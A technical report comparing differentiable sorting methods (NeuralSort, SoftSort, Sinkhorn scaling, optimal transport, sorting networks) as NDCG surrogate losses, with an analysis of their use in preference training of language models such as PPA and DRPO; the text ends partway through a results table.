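The same temperature can therefore produce very different amounts of blur in the two methods, especially in long lists of closely spaced scores. NeuralSort spreads each rank over roughly $\sqrt{\tau/d}$ places, and SoftSort over roughly $\tau/d$. If the scores fill a fixed range, a longer list has smaller gaps. Before dividing by $\tau$, the largest lead in the logits is $K - 1$ times the range for NeuralSort but equal to the range for SoftSort (derived here). A temperature chosen for NeuralSort on lists of 200 is therefore a poor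 guide for lists of eight.

Prillo and Eisenschlos also show that when neighbouring sorted numbers are all a distance $d$ apart, NeuralSort at temperature $\tau$ is identical to squared-distance SoftSort at temperature $d\tau$. In their speed comparison, on vectors of up to 4,000 numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, they used a temperature of 100 for NeuralSort and 0.03 for squared-distance SoftSort. For 4,000 evenly spaced numbers, the rule converts 100 to 0.025 (calculated here), close to the 0.03 they used.

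When the gaps are unequal, the weights in NeuralSort also depend on the scores in between. In the top row, B leads C by the gap between B and A plus three times the gap between A and C. Moving A down towards C, with B and C fixed, shrinks that lead and so raises C's weight relative to B's. In SoftSort, A's score has no effect on the ratio between B's weight and C's.

### Tests on sorting images

The standard test for these methods uses images of four-digit handwritten numbers. A network scores each image to sort a list of them, and the training data contain only the correct order, not the numbers. The loss is the cross-entropy between the soft permutation matrix and the true one, and does not involve NDCG.

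Prillo and Eisenschlos found little difference between NeuralSort and SoftSort. NeuralSort ordered 79.7% of five-image lists perfectly and SoftSort 79.6%, and with fifteen images they managed 25.3% and 25.6%. The two were also about equal at predicting the median number and at nearest-neighbour image classification, although SoftSort did slightly better on one of the three classification datasets (92.0% against 90.7%). In a simple test that used gradient descent to sort a vector of 4,000 numbers, SoftSort with absolute distances converged more slowly than NeuralSort, but SoftSort with squared distances converged about as fast.

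SoftSort ran up to six times faster than the original NeuralSort code on vectors of 4,000 numbers, largely because that code computed a matrix product inefficiently. After Prillo and Eisenschlos fixed this, NeuralSort took 80% longer than SoftSort on a CPU and 40% longer on a GPU. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025), which builds a ranking loss on soft permutation matrices, still describes SoftSort as the lighter option. With eight responses per prompt, each method's matrix has 64 entries, so speed is no reason to prefer one method over the other.

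The training set-up seems to matter more than the choice between NeuralSort and SoftSort. For NeuralSort on lists of five images, Grover and colleagues reported 83.7%, Prillo and Eisenschlos 79.7%, and Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Newton Losses*, 71.3%. Petersen and colleagues then raised their figure to 83.9% by rescaling the gradient of the loss with an estimate of the loss's curvature, while still training the network by gradient descent. They attribute the low initial figure to vanishing or exploding gradients, which they also find with SoftSort.

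### Turning the matrix into an NDCG surrogate

In *PiRank* (2020), Swezey, Grover and colleagues put the soft matrix where the exact permutation matrix stands in the formula for NDCG:

$$\widehat{\text{NDCG}}\text{@}k = \frac{1}{\text{IDCG@}k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} D(i) \sum_{j=1}^{K} \hat P_{ij}\, G_j$$

The inner sum is the soft gain at rank $i$, an average of all the gains weighted by row $i$. The loss is one minus the NDCG surrogate. To cut off at rank $k$, the loss keeps only the first $k$ rows, so it doesn't need the extra sigmoid that ApproxNDCG uses to drop responses below rank $k$. PiRank uses the NeuralSort matrix, but any soft permutation matrix would work.

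NeuralNDCG, from Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, uses the same formula but rescales the NeuralSort matrix until its columns also sum to one (see the next section) before multiplying by the gains. The loss is the negative of this surrogate.

In the example, the exact gains in the model's order are 2, 3, 1 and 0. At $\tau = 0.3$, the PiRank formula turns them into soft gains of 2.25, 2.34, 1.22 and 0.31 with NeuralSort, and 2.09, 2.19, 1.27 and 0.56 with SoftSort. The true NDCG is 0.922. The surrogate is 0.939 with NeuralSort, a bias of +0.016, and 0.913 with SoftSort, a bias of −0.010. ApproxNDCG at the same temperature gives 0.818, a bias of −0.104 (all calculated here). ApproxNDCG computes each discount from an averaged rank, which underrates responses near the top, whereas PiRank averages the discounts themselves.

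The NeuralSort soft gains add up to 6.12, while the true gains add up to 6. The columns for A and C each sum to 1.06 and those for B and D to 0.94, so the matrix counts A's large gain slightly more than once. Swezey and colleagues state that their loss lies between 0 and 1, as NDCG does, but this surplus can push the surrogate above 1. If the four scores were in the right order with the same spacing, and the gains were 1, 1, 1 and 0, the surrogate would be 1.004 (calculated for this report).

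### Does the gradient point the right way?

With a steep sigmoid, the gradient of ApproxNDCG can push a better response further below a worse one, as it does to A in the running example at a temperature of 0.1. At the same temperature, the gradient of the PiRank formula raises A's score and lowers B's with both NeuralSort and SoftSort. The derivatives with respect to A's and B's scores, calculated for this report, are +0.062 and −0.043 for NeuralSort, and +0.064 and −0.040 for SoftSort.

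A simple case shows why. Take two responses next to each other at ranks 1 and 2, with the rest of the list too far away to matter. If A has a share $p$ of rank 1 and B has the remainder, then B has the share $p$ of rank 2. The surrogate changes with $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{\big(D(1) - D(2)\big)\,\big(G_A - G_B\big)}{\text{IDCG}}$$

This is positive whenever A has the larger gain, however slightly, and raising A's score always raises $p$. ApproxNDCG needs a much larger difference in gain in the same situation. This avoids the worst problem with ApproxNDCG on short lists, although the argument doesn't extend to a response with several close neighbours, where the column sums matter.

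Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski also prefer their method because the sigmoid in ApproxNDCG can cause vanishing gradients. This argument is weak because, in a list of two, the NeuralSort weights are exactly the sigmoid of the score gap divided by the temperature, so they saturate in the same way. In longer lists, the NeuralSort weight on a response shrinks exponentially with the square of its distance in places from the rank, which is faster than a sigmoid at the same temperature. A response far below its proper rank therefore gets almost no gradient directly from that rank and has to move up past its neighbours one at a time.

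### PiRank on search data

Swezey and colleagues tested PiRank on the Web30K and Yahoo datasets, with up to 200 documents per query. They trained the same network, with three hidden layers, on each loss. The table shows NDCG on the test queries as a percentage. LambdaRank weights pairs of documents by their effect on NDCG, as LiPO-λ does with responses. The NeuralSort row gives results for a cross-entropy loss on the same soft matrix that PiRank uses.

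| Loss | Web30K NDCG@1 | Web30K NDCG@5 | Web30K NDCG@10 | Yahoo NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 33.2 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 65.0 |
| LambdaRank | 39.2 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 67.6 |
| NeuralSort, cross-entropy | 37.3 | 40.2 | 43.1 | 68.1 |
| ApproxNDCG | 42.3 | 41.5 | 43.4 | 69.0 |
| PiRank | 42.5 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 69.4 |

PiRank beat every other method tested by a statistically significant margin at cut-offs of 5 and above. ApproxNDCG did about as well at the top of the list, and had a higher NDCG@1 on Yahoo (66.9 against 66.2). The appendix gives a temperature of 1,000 for PiRank and lists other loss settings only where they differ from the software's defaults, which implies that ApproxNDCG ran at its default steepness. PiRank's lead of about one point might not hold if both methods were carefully tuned.

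The comparison between PiRank and the cross-entropy loss is more informative, because both use the same relaxation and temperature. On Web30K, training for NDCG instead of the exact permutation raises NDCG@1 by 5 points and NDCG@5 by more than 2, though the cross-entropy loss orders slightly more pairs correctly (63.5% against 63.0%). Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski point out that cross-entropy needs one correct permutation as its target, while graded labels leave many documents tied and so allow many correct permutations.

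Swezey and colleagues also report better results from straight-through estimation, which computes the loss with the exact sort and the gradient with the soft matrix. This technique can't change the gradient for this loss, because the surrogate is linear in the matrix and so its derivative with respect to each entry doesn't depend on which matrix the loss uses (derived here). Any improvement must come from something else, such as chance or the choice of when to stop training.

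### Longer lists

In a smaller set of experiments on Web30K, training PiRank on lists of 100 documents instead of 10 raised its NDCG@1 from 0.257 to 0.371 on test lists of 100. But NeuralSort compares every pair of scores, so its computation grows with the square of the list length, even when the loss uses only the first few rows.

PiRank reduces the computation with a soft version of merge sort. It splits the list into groups, applies NeuralSort within each group, and passes only the top few soft scores on to the next round. In an example from the paper with a cut-off of two, six scores are split into two groups of three. The top two from each group go to a final NeuralSort, which picks the best two of those four. Multiplying the soft matrices from each round gives the top rows for the whole list. With $t$ rounds and a small fixed cut-off, the computation grows as $K^{1 + 1/t}$ instead of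 $K^2$. On artificial lists of 125 to 3,375 items, training time grew much more slowly with three rounds than with one. All the results in the table use a single round, which is plain NeuralSort and is enough for a list of eight responses.

### NeuralNDCG on search data

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski used a small transformer that scores all the documents for a query together. In training, they cut or padded each list to 240 documents. They tested on Web30K and Istella, and the table gives some of their results as percentages. ListNet applies a softmax cross-entropy to the scores of the whole list, and RMSE trains the network to predict each document's label.

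| Loss | Web30K NDCG@5 | Web30K NDCG@10 | Istella NDCG@5 | Istella NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG, full list | 51.56 | 53.46 | 65.69 | 70.55 |
| NeuralNDCG transposed, cut-off 10 | 50.85 | 52.70 | 66.02 | 71.02 |
| LambdaRank, full list | 51.55 | 53.47 | 65.90 | 71.09 |
| ListNet | 50.75 | 52.80 | 65.62 | 70.70 |
| RMSE | 50.51 | 52.46 | 65.62 | 70.76 |
| ApproxNDCG | 49.07 | 50.90 | 63.14 | 67.94 |

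The transposed version sums the terms response by response instead of rank by rank. Changing the order of a sum does not change its value, so the two versions are the same function once the rescaling of the matrix has converged (derived here). Their results still differ by up to 0.37 points at the same cut-off. That difference roughly measures the noise in the experiment, although some of it may come from stopping the rescaling early. By this measure, NeuralNDCG and LambdaRank are tied.

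The lead of more than two points over ApproxNDCG is much larger than the noise, but the comparison has flaws. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski used the test set to choose the smoothness of both surrogates, settling on 1 for each. They also passed the scores through a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1, but only for NeuralNDCG, which did poorly without it. With 240 scores spread evenly over that range, a temperature of 1 blurs each NeuralSort rank over about 11 places, while SoftSort at the same temperature would blur it over about 120 (calculated for this report). ApproxNDCG also did worse here than simply predicting the labels, which suggests that its set-up was far from ideal.

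*Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence* independently compared NeuralNDCG with other ranking losses, using the same kind of transformer and tuning every loss on validation data. It found almost no difference on Web30K, where NDCG@3 was 51.01 for NeuralNDCG, 51.05 for RankNet, 51.14 for ApproxNDCG and 51.18 for LambdaRank. The Yahoo results were just as close, with NeuralNDCG again slightly behind. All the methods started from a network already trained with the ListNet loss, which probably narrowed the gaps. On film recommendations, ApproxNDCG was ahead on MovieLens, with an NDCG@20 of 0.094 against 0.090 for NeuralNDCG, but NeuralNDCG was ahead on Netflix, with 0.072 against 0.059.

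Neural networks trained with NeuralNDCG can also beat decision trees in some settings. *Generative Pre-trained Ranking Model with Over-parameterization at Web-Scale (Extended Abstract)* (2024) reports an NDCG@10 of 65.0 for NeuralNDCG and 62.6 for XGBoost, a widely used tree method, with labels for 20% of a commercial search dataset. The loss is still used in practice, and *Driving Engagement in Daily Fantasy Sports* (2026) describes a ranking system trained with it. There is much less evidence about SoftSort as an NDCG surrogate, and it trailed ApproxNDCG in the comparison by Thonet and colleagues.

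## Sinkhorn scaling and optimal transport: making every column sum to one

In the running example at $\tau = 0.3$, the NeuralSort matrix gives A and C slightly more than one unit of weight in total (1.06 each) and B and D slightly less (0.94 each). Responses in the middle of the list get too much because they have neighbours on both sides. A takes more than a fifth of rank 1 and more than a fifth of rank 3, while B takes that much only of rank 2, besides its own. SoftSort has the same defect, with sums of 1.055 and 0.945. (All figures for small lists in what follows are worked here unless a source is named.)

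Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski illustrate the defect with six labels that sum to 14. After soft sorting at $\tau = 1$, the six values in their table sum to 13.78. The printed total is 10.388, which makes the shortfall look far larger than it is.

### How much harm the defect does

A surplus can push the surrogate well above 1. Suppose two good responses with gain 1 tie for the top score, and a bad response with gain 0 trails them by exactly $\tau$. NDCG is 1 however the tie breaks. With the bad response in the last column, NeuralSort gives

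$$\hat P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.488 & 0.488 & 0.024 \\ 0.422 & 0.422 & 0.155 \\ 0.212 & 0.212 & 0.576 \end{pmatrix}$$

The good responses' columns each sum to 1.12, and the surrogate is 1.055. Moving the bad response further down raises the surrogate slightly, to 1.056 at a gap of about $1.15\tau$, and then lowers it towards 1. Beyond that gap, the gradient pulls the bad response back up towards the good ones. The order stays correct, so this case is fairly harmless.

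A column sum below one can do more damage. Suppose eight responses tie, as they do at the start of training on reference-relative scores, and only one of them has any gain. Each response gets an eighth of every rank, and the surrogate is 0.494. Raising the good response's score by $0.1\tau$ puts it first, so the true NDCG becomes 1, but the surrogate falls to 0.363. The good response gains a little weight at rank 1 and loses weight at the seven other ranks, so its column sum drops to 0.63. The surrogate stays below 0.494 until the lead reaches about $1.9\tau$.

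Automatic differentiation usually takes the slope of an absolute value at zero to be zero, so the first gradient step still goes the right way here. The problem starts once the tie breaks, and it is worst when one response stands out from the rest. If the gains are spread evenly around their average, the errors at the top and bottom of the list largely cancel.

### Alternating between columns and rows

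Sinkhorn scaling repairs the matrix by repeating two steps:

1. Divide every entry by the sum of its column, so that the columns sum to one.
2. Divide every entry by the sum of its row, so that the rows sum to one again.

The second step partly undoes the first, but by less each time. Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that the process converges to a doubly stochastic matrix if every entry of the starting matrix is positive. NeuralSort matrices meet this condition because they are produced by a softmax.

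In the running example, B starts with 0.721 of rank 1. Dividing by its column sum of 0.942 raises this to 0.766. The first row now adds up to 1.029, and dividing by that brings B's entry down to 0.744. After a second round it is 0.750, and the whole matrix, with columns in the order A, B, C, D, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.238 & 0.750 & 0.012 & 0.000 \\ 0.551 & 0.235 & 0.203 & 0.012 \\ 0.203 & 0.012 & 0.551 & 0.235 \\ 0.012 & 0.000 & 0.238 & 0.750 \end{pmatrix}$$

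| | Columns A and C | Columns B and D | NDCG surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSort | 1.058 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| After one round | 1.015 | 0.985 | 0.927 |
| After two rounds | 1.004 | 0.996 | 0.924 |
| In the limit | 1 | 1 | 0.924 |

In NeuralNDCG, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski stop the scaling when every row and column sum is within $10^{-6}$ of one, or after 30 rounds. Zhao and colleagues use the same loss on language models and keep the scaling because, they argue, unscaled gains can have a disproportionate influence at some ranks. They also trained a model without the scaling for comparison.

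The scaled surrogate can't exceed 1. By Birkhoff's theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, so the surrogate is a weighted average of the true NDCGs of different orders, each of which is at most 1. In the three-response case, scaling lowers the surrogate from 1.055 to 0.967, and the scaled value rises towards 1 as the bad response moves away. In the eight-response case, raising the good response's score by $0.1\tau$ after scaling is added lifts the surrogate from 0.494 to 0.571.

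Scaling does not always bring the surrogate much closer to NDCG. In the running example, the scaled surrogate in the table is very close to the true value of 0.922, partly because two errors happen to offset each other. Mixing A into rank 1 raises the surrogate, and mixing worse responses into the upper ranks lowers it. If the four scores were in the right order with the same spacing, the bias would be −0.035 without scaling and −0.031 with it.

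Scaling also removes NeuralSort's guarantee that the largest entry in each row identifies the right response. In the running example at $\tau = 1.3$, B has the largest share of both rank 1 and rank 2. This doesn't matter for the loss, because computing it never requires extracting a single order from the matrix.

### Sorting as optimal transport

*Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (Cuturi, Teboul and Vert, 2019) uses Sinkhorn's procedure to build the soft sort itself. Optimal transport moves a set of weights to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the weights sit at the $K$ scores, and the destinations are $K$ evenly spaced points, one for each rank, running from $g_1 = 1$ for the best rank down to $g_K = 0$ for the worst. Moving score $s_j$ to rank $i$ costs $(g_i - s_j)^2$. The lowest-cost plan sends the highest score to the highest point, the next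 score to the next point, and so on, which sorts the scores.

That plan jumps when two scores change places, so it has no useful gradient. Cuturi and colleagues add a penalty that favours spreading the weight. They choose the doubly stochastic matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(g_i - s_j)^2 + \tau_{\text{OT}} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(\log P_{ij} - 1)$$

The second sum is the negative of an entropy. The strength $\tau_{\text{OT}}$ (their $\varepsilon$) acts as a temperature. Near zero the plan approaches the exact sort, and at very high values every response gets an equal share of every rank. The solution has the form

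$$P_{ij} = u_i \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(g_i - s_j)^2}{\tau_{\text{OT}}}\right) v_j$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the factors by which Sinkhorn scaling multiplies each row and column.

This turns out to be the matrix that NeuralNDCG already uses. Expanding the square gives $2g_i s_j$ and two other terms, one that depends only on the row and one that depends only on the column. The scaling factors absorb both. In NeuralSort, the total distance of response $j$ from the others depends only on the column, so scaling absorbs that too. What remains in each case is a product of rank and score, and the two products agree when

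$$\tau_{\text{OT}} = \frac{\tau}{K - 1}$$

In the running example, NeuralSort at $\tau = 0.3$ with full Sinkhorn scaling is identical to optimal transport at $\tau_{\text{OT}} = 0.1$ (derived here). Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski suggest replacing NeuralSort with optimal transport as future work, but their method already does this, except for how the scores are prepared.

The equivalence also explains why scaling helps so much when scores tie. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) points out that the distances in NeuralSort are absolute values, which make its gradient jump at ties. The paper's code libraries smooth the absolute value to avoid this. Full Sinkhorn scaling avoids it by removing the distance term. The paper also describes SoftSort as a shortened version of the transport method that uses the sorted scores as the destinations and normalises the rows only once.

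A doubly stochastic matrix also provides soft ranks, because each column is a set of weights over the ranks:

$$\hat r_j = \sum_{i=1}^{K} i\, P_{ij}$$

For the running example at $\tau = 0.3$, the soft ranks are 1.26 for B, 1.99 for A, 3.01 for C and 3.74 for D. These ranks could go into the discount, as in ApproxNDCG, or the matrix could multiply the gains directly.

### Rescaling the scores first

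Before running this procedure, Cuturi and colleagues subtract the list's mean from each score, divide by the list's standard deviation, and map the result to between 0 and 1 with a logistic or arctangent function. This lets them use the same temperature, usually 0.01 or 0.001, whatever the range of the original scores. They call the step crucial for numerical stability and for keeping the gradients consistent during training.

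Dividing scores by their standard deviation fails at the start of language model training, because the reference-relative scores are all equal and their standard deviation is zero. A small constant in the denominator would prevent the division by zero, but once the scores differ by more than that constant, the rescaling stretches tiny differences to the same spread as large ones. On search data, NeuralNDCG used only a tanh, which limits large scores but leaves small ones almost unchanged.

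On the image-sorting test, Cuturi and colleagues' method ordered 81.1% of five-image lists perfectly, compared with 77.7% for NeuralSort with the same network. With fifteen images, the figures were 12.6% and 9.7%. The two methods differ only in column scaling and score preparation, so this is some evidence that one or both help. But published results for NeuralSort on the five-image test range from 71% to 84%, so a three-point lead is weak evidence.

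*Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (Mena, Belanger and colleagues, 2018) adds random noise to a matrix of logits, divides by a temperature and applies Sinkhorn scaling, which produces random soft permutation matrices. The method is designed for problems where the permutation itself is unknown, such as jigsaw puzzles. NeuralNDCG leaves out the noise. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski tried a noisy version of NeuralSort and found similar results.

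### Low temperatures and the cost of the gradient

Cuturi and colleagues note that a lower temperature generally requires more rounds, although they rarely needed more than 100. In the running example, each round at $\tau = 0.3$ removes about three quarters of the error in the column sums, and eight rounds are enough to reach $10^{-6}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, each round removes only 18% of the error, and reaching $10^{-6}$ would take about 40 rounds.

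Stopping the scaling early hardly matters for NeuralNDCG, because at low temperatures the NeuralSort matrix is already close to a permutation matrix. At $\tau = 0.1$ its column sums are off by only 0.002 before any scaling, and by about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ after 30 rounds. The transport method converges to the same matrix, but stopping early would do more harm there. With the raw scores and the equivalent temperature, its column sums are off by as much as 0.57 after the first row normalisation. Cuturi and colleagues recommend working with logarithms at low temperatures, because the exponentials can become too small for the computer to represent.

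One way to get a gradient is to let automatic differentiation work backwards through every round. Another is to differentiate the conditions that the final matrix satisfies, but this requires solving a system of linear equations. Working backwards requires keeping the intermediate matrices in memory. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020, *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*) found that the transport method ran out of GPU memory on batches of 128 lists once the lists reached 1,000 items. With eight responses, 30 rounds of two steps produce 3,840 numbers per prompt, which take up negligible memory compared with the language model.

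### Sorting networks

A sorting network can produce a doubly stochastic matrix without iterative scaling. It is a fixed schedule of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2021) makes each swap partial. A sigmoid of the score gap gives $p$, and each item keeps a share $p$ of its own place and takes a share $1 - p$ of the other's. The matrix for each partial swap is doubly stochastic, and so is any product of doubly stochastic matrices, so every column of the final matrix sums to one.

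The simplest schedule, the odd-even network, compares neighbours in $K$ layers. The bitonic network needs fewer: six layers instead of eight for a list of eight items. Each layer blurs items with similar scores, while widely separated items produce almost no gradient. Petersen and colleagues reduce both problems by transforming the score gaps before applying the sigmoid. They found this necessary for good results only in networks of more than 21 layers, though it also helped smaller ones.

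One disadvantage of sorting networks is that the soft matrix depends on the input order of the responses. In the running example, an odd-even network with sigmoids at $\tau = 0.3$ gives A a 0.38 share of rank 1 if the responses enter as A, B, C, D, but 0.21 if they enter as D, C, A, B. NeuralSort and the transport method give the same answer for any input order. A developer who uses a sorting network should probably shuffle each list, especially if the dataset stores the best response first.

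In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) chose an odd-even sorting network for DRPO, their method for training language models. They argue that matrices like NeuralSort's overestimate gains and severely distort the surrogate. The distortion is severe in the eight-response case above, but it is an underestimate. Sinkhorn scaling fixes the column sums, so their argument is no reason to abandon NeuralSort. Their network replaces the sigmoid with a function whose slope falls as the inverse square of the score gap instead of exponentially, so badly misplaced responses keep more of their gradient.

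Sorting networks are also fast on long lists. In tests by Paulus and colleagues on 4,096 numbers, a forward and backward pass took 1 millisecond with a sorting network, 16 with SoftSort and 37 with NeuralSort, and optimal transport was even slower. The advantage disappears on lists of eight. When Zhou and colleagues timed the loss computation for a small language model at that length, NeuralSort, PiRank, Fast Soft Sort and both kinds of sorting network all took between 0.25 and 0.27 seconds.

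### Fast Soft Sort

Fast Soft Sort, the method of Blondel and colleagues, does not use the matrix. Each ranking of $K$ responses is a list of the numbers 1 to $K$ in some order, so it is a point in $K$-dimensional space. The permutahedron is the solid shape with these points as its corners, and the soft ranks are the point of this shape nearest to $-s/\tau$. The method finds that point exactly by sorting the scores and then averaging neighbouring values where necessary, which takes time proportional to $K \log K$. The derivatives are also exact. The method can output soft ranks or softly sorted values, and an NDCG surrogate can put the soft ranks into the discount as ApproxNDCG does.

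The standard version saturates abruptly. When every gap between neighbouring scores is at least $\tau$, the soft ranks equal the true ranks and the gradient is exactly zero (derived here). In the running example at $\tau = 0.6$, the ranks are 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, and they depend on every score. At any temperature below 0.3, the model would get no signal to correct the order of A and B.

In image classification, Blondel and colleagues matched the accuracy of the transport method and cut training time on 100 classes from 29 hours to 21. Comparing every pair with a sigmoid, as ApproxNDCG does, took 16 hours because it runs efficiently on a GPU, but was no more accurate than the ordinary classification loss.

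### Averaging the gains or averaging the labels

Once a soft matrix is available, there are two ways to work out the gain at each rank. NeuralNDCG averages the gains. DRPO's surrogate, diffNDCG, averages the labels first and then computes the gain of the result:

$$\text{diffNDCG} = \frac{1}{\text{IDCG}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} D(i)\left(2^{\hat\psi_i} - 1\right), \qquad \hat\psi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \hat P_{ij}\,\psi_j$$

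The two agree when the matrix is a permutation matrix. Otherwise diffNDCG is smaller, because $2^\psi$ is convex and so, by Jensen's inequality, the gain of an average label is at most the average gain. If responses with labels 1 and 0 share a rank equally, the average gain is 0.5, but the gain of the average label is $2^{0.5} - 1 = 0.414$. For labels between 0 and 1, the difference at any rank is at most 0.086. It can be much larger for search data with labels from 0 to 4, where an equal mixture of the two extremes has an average gain of 7.5 but the gain of the average label is only 3.

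Averaging labels instead of gains also affects the gradient. Suppose a response with label 0 is ranked first and one with label 1 is ranked second, and let $p$ be the better response's share of rank 1. With averaged gains, the surrogate rises steadily from 0.631 at $p = 0$ to 1 at $p = 1$. With averaged labels, it first falls to 0.616 at $p = 0.17$, because value at rank 2 drops faster than value at rank 1 grows. It returns to 0.631 only at about $p = 0.34$. If a sigmoid sets the shares, the gradient pushes the two responses further into the wrong order whenever the worse response's score is more than $1.6\tau$ higher.

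At the top of the list, this happens only if the labels differ by more than 0.66, but at ranks 2 and 3 a difference of 0.34 is enough (derived here). ApproxNDCG with a steep sigmoid fails when two gains are too similar, whereas diffNDCG fails when the labels are far apart, which is when a wrong order lowers NDCG the most. A higher temperature avoids the problem by keeping the shares closer to one half, and averaging the gains avoids it at any temperature.

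## What happened when language models were trained this way

Two research groups have trained language models on NDCG surrogates and compared them with other losses, with results that seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that a loss built on NeuralSort outperformed eight others. Zhou and colleagues found that a loss of the same kind did about as well as ordinary DPO with one pair of responses per prompt, and much worse than several losses that used all the responses. Column scaling probably explains much of the disagreement.

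### PPA: NeuralNDCG on lists of eight

Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), which Zhao and colleagues first called Ordinal Preference Optimization, is NeuralNDCG applied to reference-relative scores, with 50 rounds of Sinkhorn scaling. The training set has about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. Each prompt has nine responses, four from UltraFeedback and five from a Llama3-8B model, so a list of eight leaves out only one. The reward model ArmoRM labelled all the responses.

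Zhao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-0.5B, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The main measure is the win rate, the percentage of prompts for which a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. On 1,968 held-out prompts, the judges were ArmoRM and a second reward model that compares two responses directly (the pair judge). GPT-4 Turbo judged responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and the 80 questions of MT-Bench. Win rates from ArmoRM deserve less weight because it also supplied the training labels.

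The baseline losses include three versions of DPO. One uses only the best and worst responses, another compares the best with each of the other seven, and the last uses all 28 pairs. SLiC also uses all pairs, but its loss for each pair decreases linearly until the better response leads by 1, then stays at zero.

| Loss | Qwen, pair judge | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Mistral, pair judge | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Llama, pair judge | Llama, AlpacaEval |
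|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 60.75 | 57.95 | 71.90 | 74.75 | not given | not given |
| DPO, best against the rest | 60.32 | 58.74 | 84.43 | 86.69 | not given | not given |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.82 | 57.23 | 85.34 | 82.79 | 72.96 | 59.64 |
| RankNet | 62.27 | 58.94 | 85.61 | 86.94 | not given | not given |
| SLiC | 63.31 | 61.00 | 84.12 | 83.27 | 72.84 | 60.20 |
| LiPO-λ | 62.30 | 58.72 | 85.11 | 86.13 | 71.80 | 60.38 |
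| ListMLE | 63.03 | 57.05 | 83.79 | 83.46 | 72.46 | 59.83 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.46 | 58.16 | 82.04 | 85.80 | not given | not given |
| PPA | 64.25 | 61.64 | 84.98 | 87.54 | 74.34 | 61.32 |

### How much of the lead is real

PPA has the best result in five of the six columns, but its margins are small. On 1,968 prompts, a win rate of 64% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. PPA's lead of 0.43 points over all-pairs DPO on Qwen is about eight prompts. Both models answered the same prompts, so the lead would be statistically significant only if the judge's verdicts on the two models differed on fewer than about 20 prompts (calculated for this report).

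The study's RankNet and all-pairs DPO results may also show how much its scores vary by chance. Zhao and colleagues give no formula for RankNet, but in its usual form it is the same loss as all-pairs DPO. If they used that form, the same loss produced pair-judge results 1.6 points apart on Qwen and AlpacaEval results 4.2 points apart on Mistral. Both gaps are larger than PPA's lead over the next-best method in any column. The settings for the two larger models list a single random seed, and the study reports no variation between training runs.

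Results outside the table are less favourable to PPA. It comes sixth of nine on MT-Bench with Qwen, although the benchmark's 80 questions are too few to distinguish scores ranging from 52.8 to 55.9. On Arena-Hard, reported only in the appendix, all-pairs DPO beats PPA on Llama by 61.64 to 60.17. PPA narrowly leads LiPO-λ on Mistral, by 80.85 to 80.71, when all four tests are averaged. Zhao and colleagues state that ApproxNDCG outperforms the existing methods, but the average printed for it on Qwen, 59.33, is an arithmetic error. Its four scores average 58.54, which puts it sixth of nine.

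Direct comparisons between trained models are better evidence for PPA. The pair judge preferred PPA's response to DPO's for 55.4% of prompts and to LiPO-λ's for 54.5%. If these figures cover all 1,968 prompts, both are at least four standard errors above 50% (calculated here). With GPT-4 as judge on AlpacaEval, PPA's win rate was 59.6% against DPO but only 51.7% against LiPO-λ. The results table doesn't specify which version of DPO was compared with PPA, which matters because the version trained only on the best and worst responses is much weaker on Mistral.

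Zhao and colleagues also recruited 20 people to compare 15 pairs of responses each, for a total of 300 pairs across three match-ups. The raters preferred PPA to the starting model 68% of the time, to DPO 55% and to LiPO-λ 54%. With about 100 pairs per match-up, the 95% margin of error is about ten points, so the results confirm that training helped but don't show whether PPA is better than DPO or LiPO-λ. The paper does not name the model that produced the responses, and the automatic win rates printed beside the human ones don't match those of any of the three models in the main results.

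PPA's lead on AlpacaEval could in principle be due to response length, because language models that act as judges tend to favour longer responses. PPA's responses average 1,120 in length (the paper gives no unit), compared with 828 for the starting model, 1,023 for SLiC and 1,054 for all-pairs DPO. But ApproxNDCG's responses are the longest, at 1,284, and LiPO-λ's are also longer than PPA's, at 1,140. Both methods score lower than PPA on AlpacaEval, so length alone is a poor explanation for its lead. The paper does not report a length-controlled win rate, which would have tested this directly.

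### Longer lists help DPO too

The next table gives pair-judge win rates for Qwen at different list lengths. Every loss uses $\beta = 0.1$ here, so SLiC's last figure is lower than in the main table.

| Loss | 2 responses | 4 responses | 6 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.75 | 63.26 | 63.03 | 63.82 |
| SLiC | 63.44 | 63.79 | 63.64 | 62.68 |
| LiPO-λ | 60.85 | 61.10 | 62.09 | 62.30 |
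| ListMLE | 60.14 | 63.57 | 62.78 | 63.03 |
| ApproxNDCG | 59.73 | 59.65 | 60.70 | 61.46 |
| PPA | 61.94 | 62.91 | 64.02 | 64.25 |

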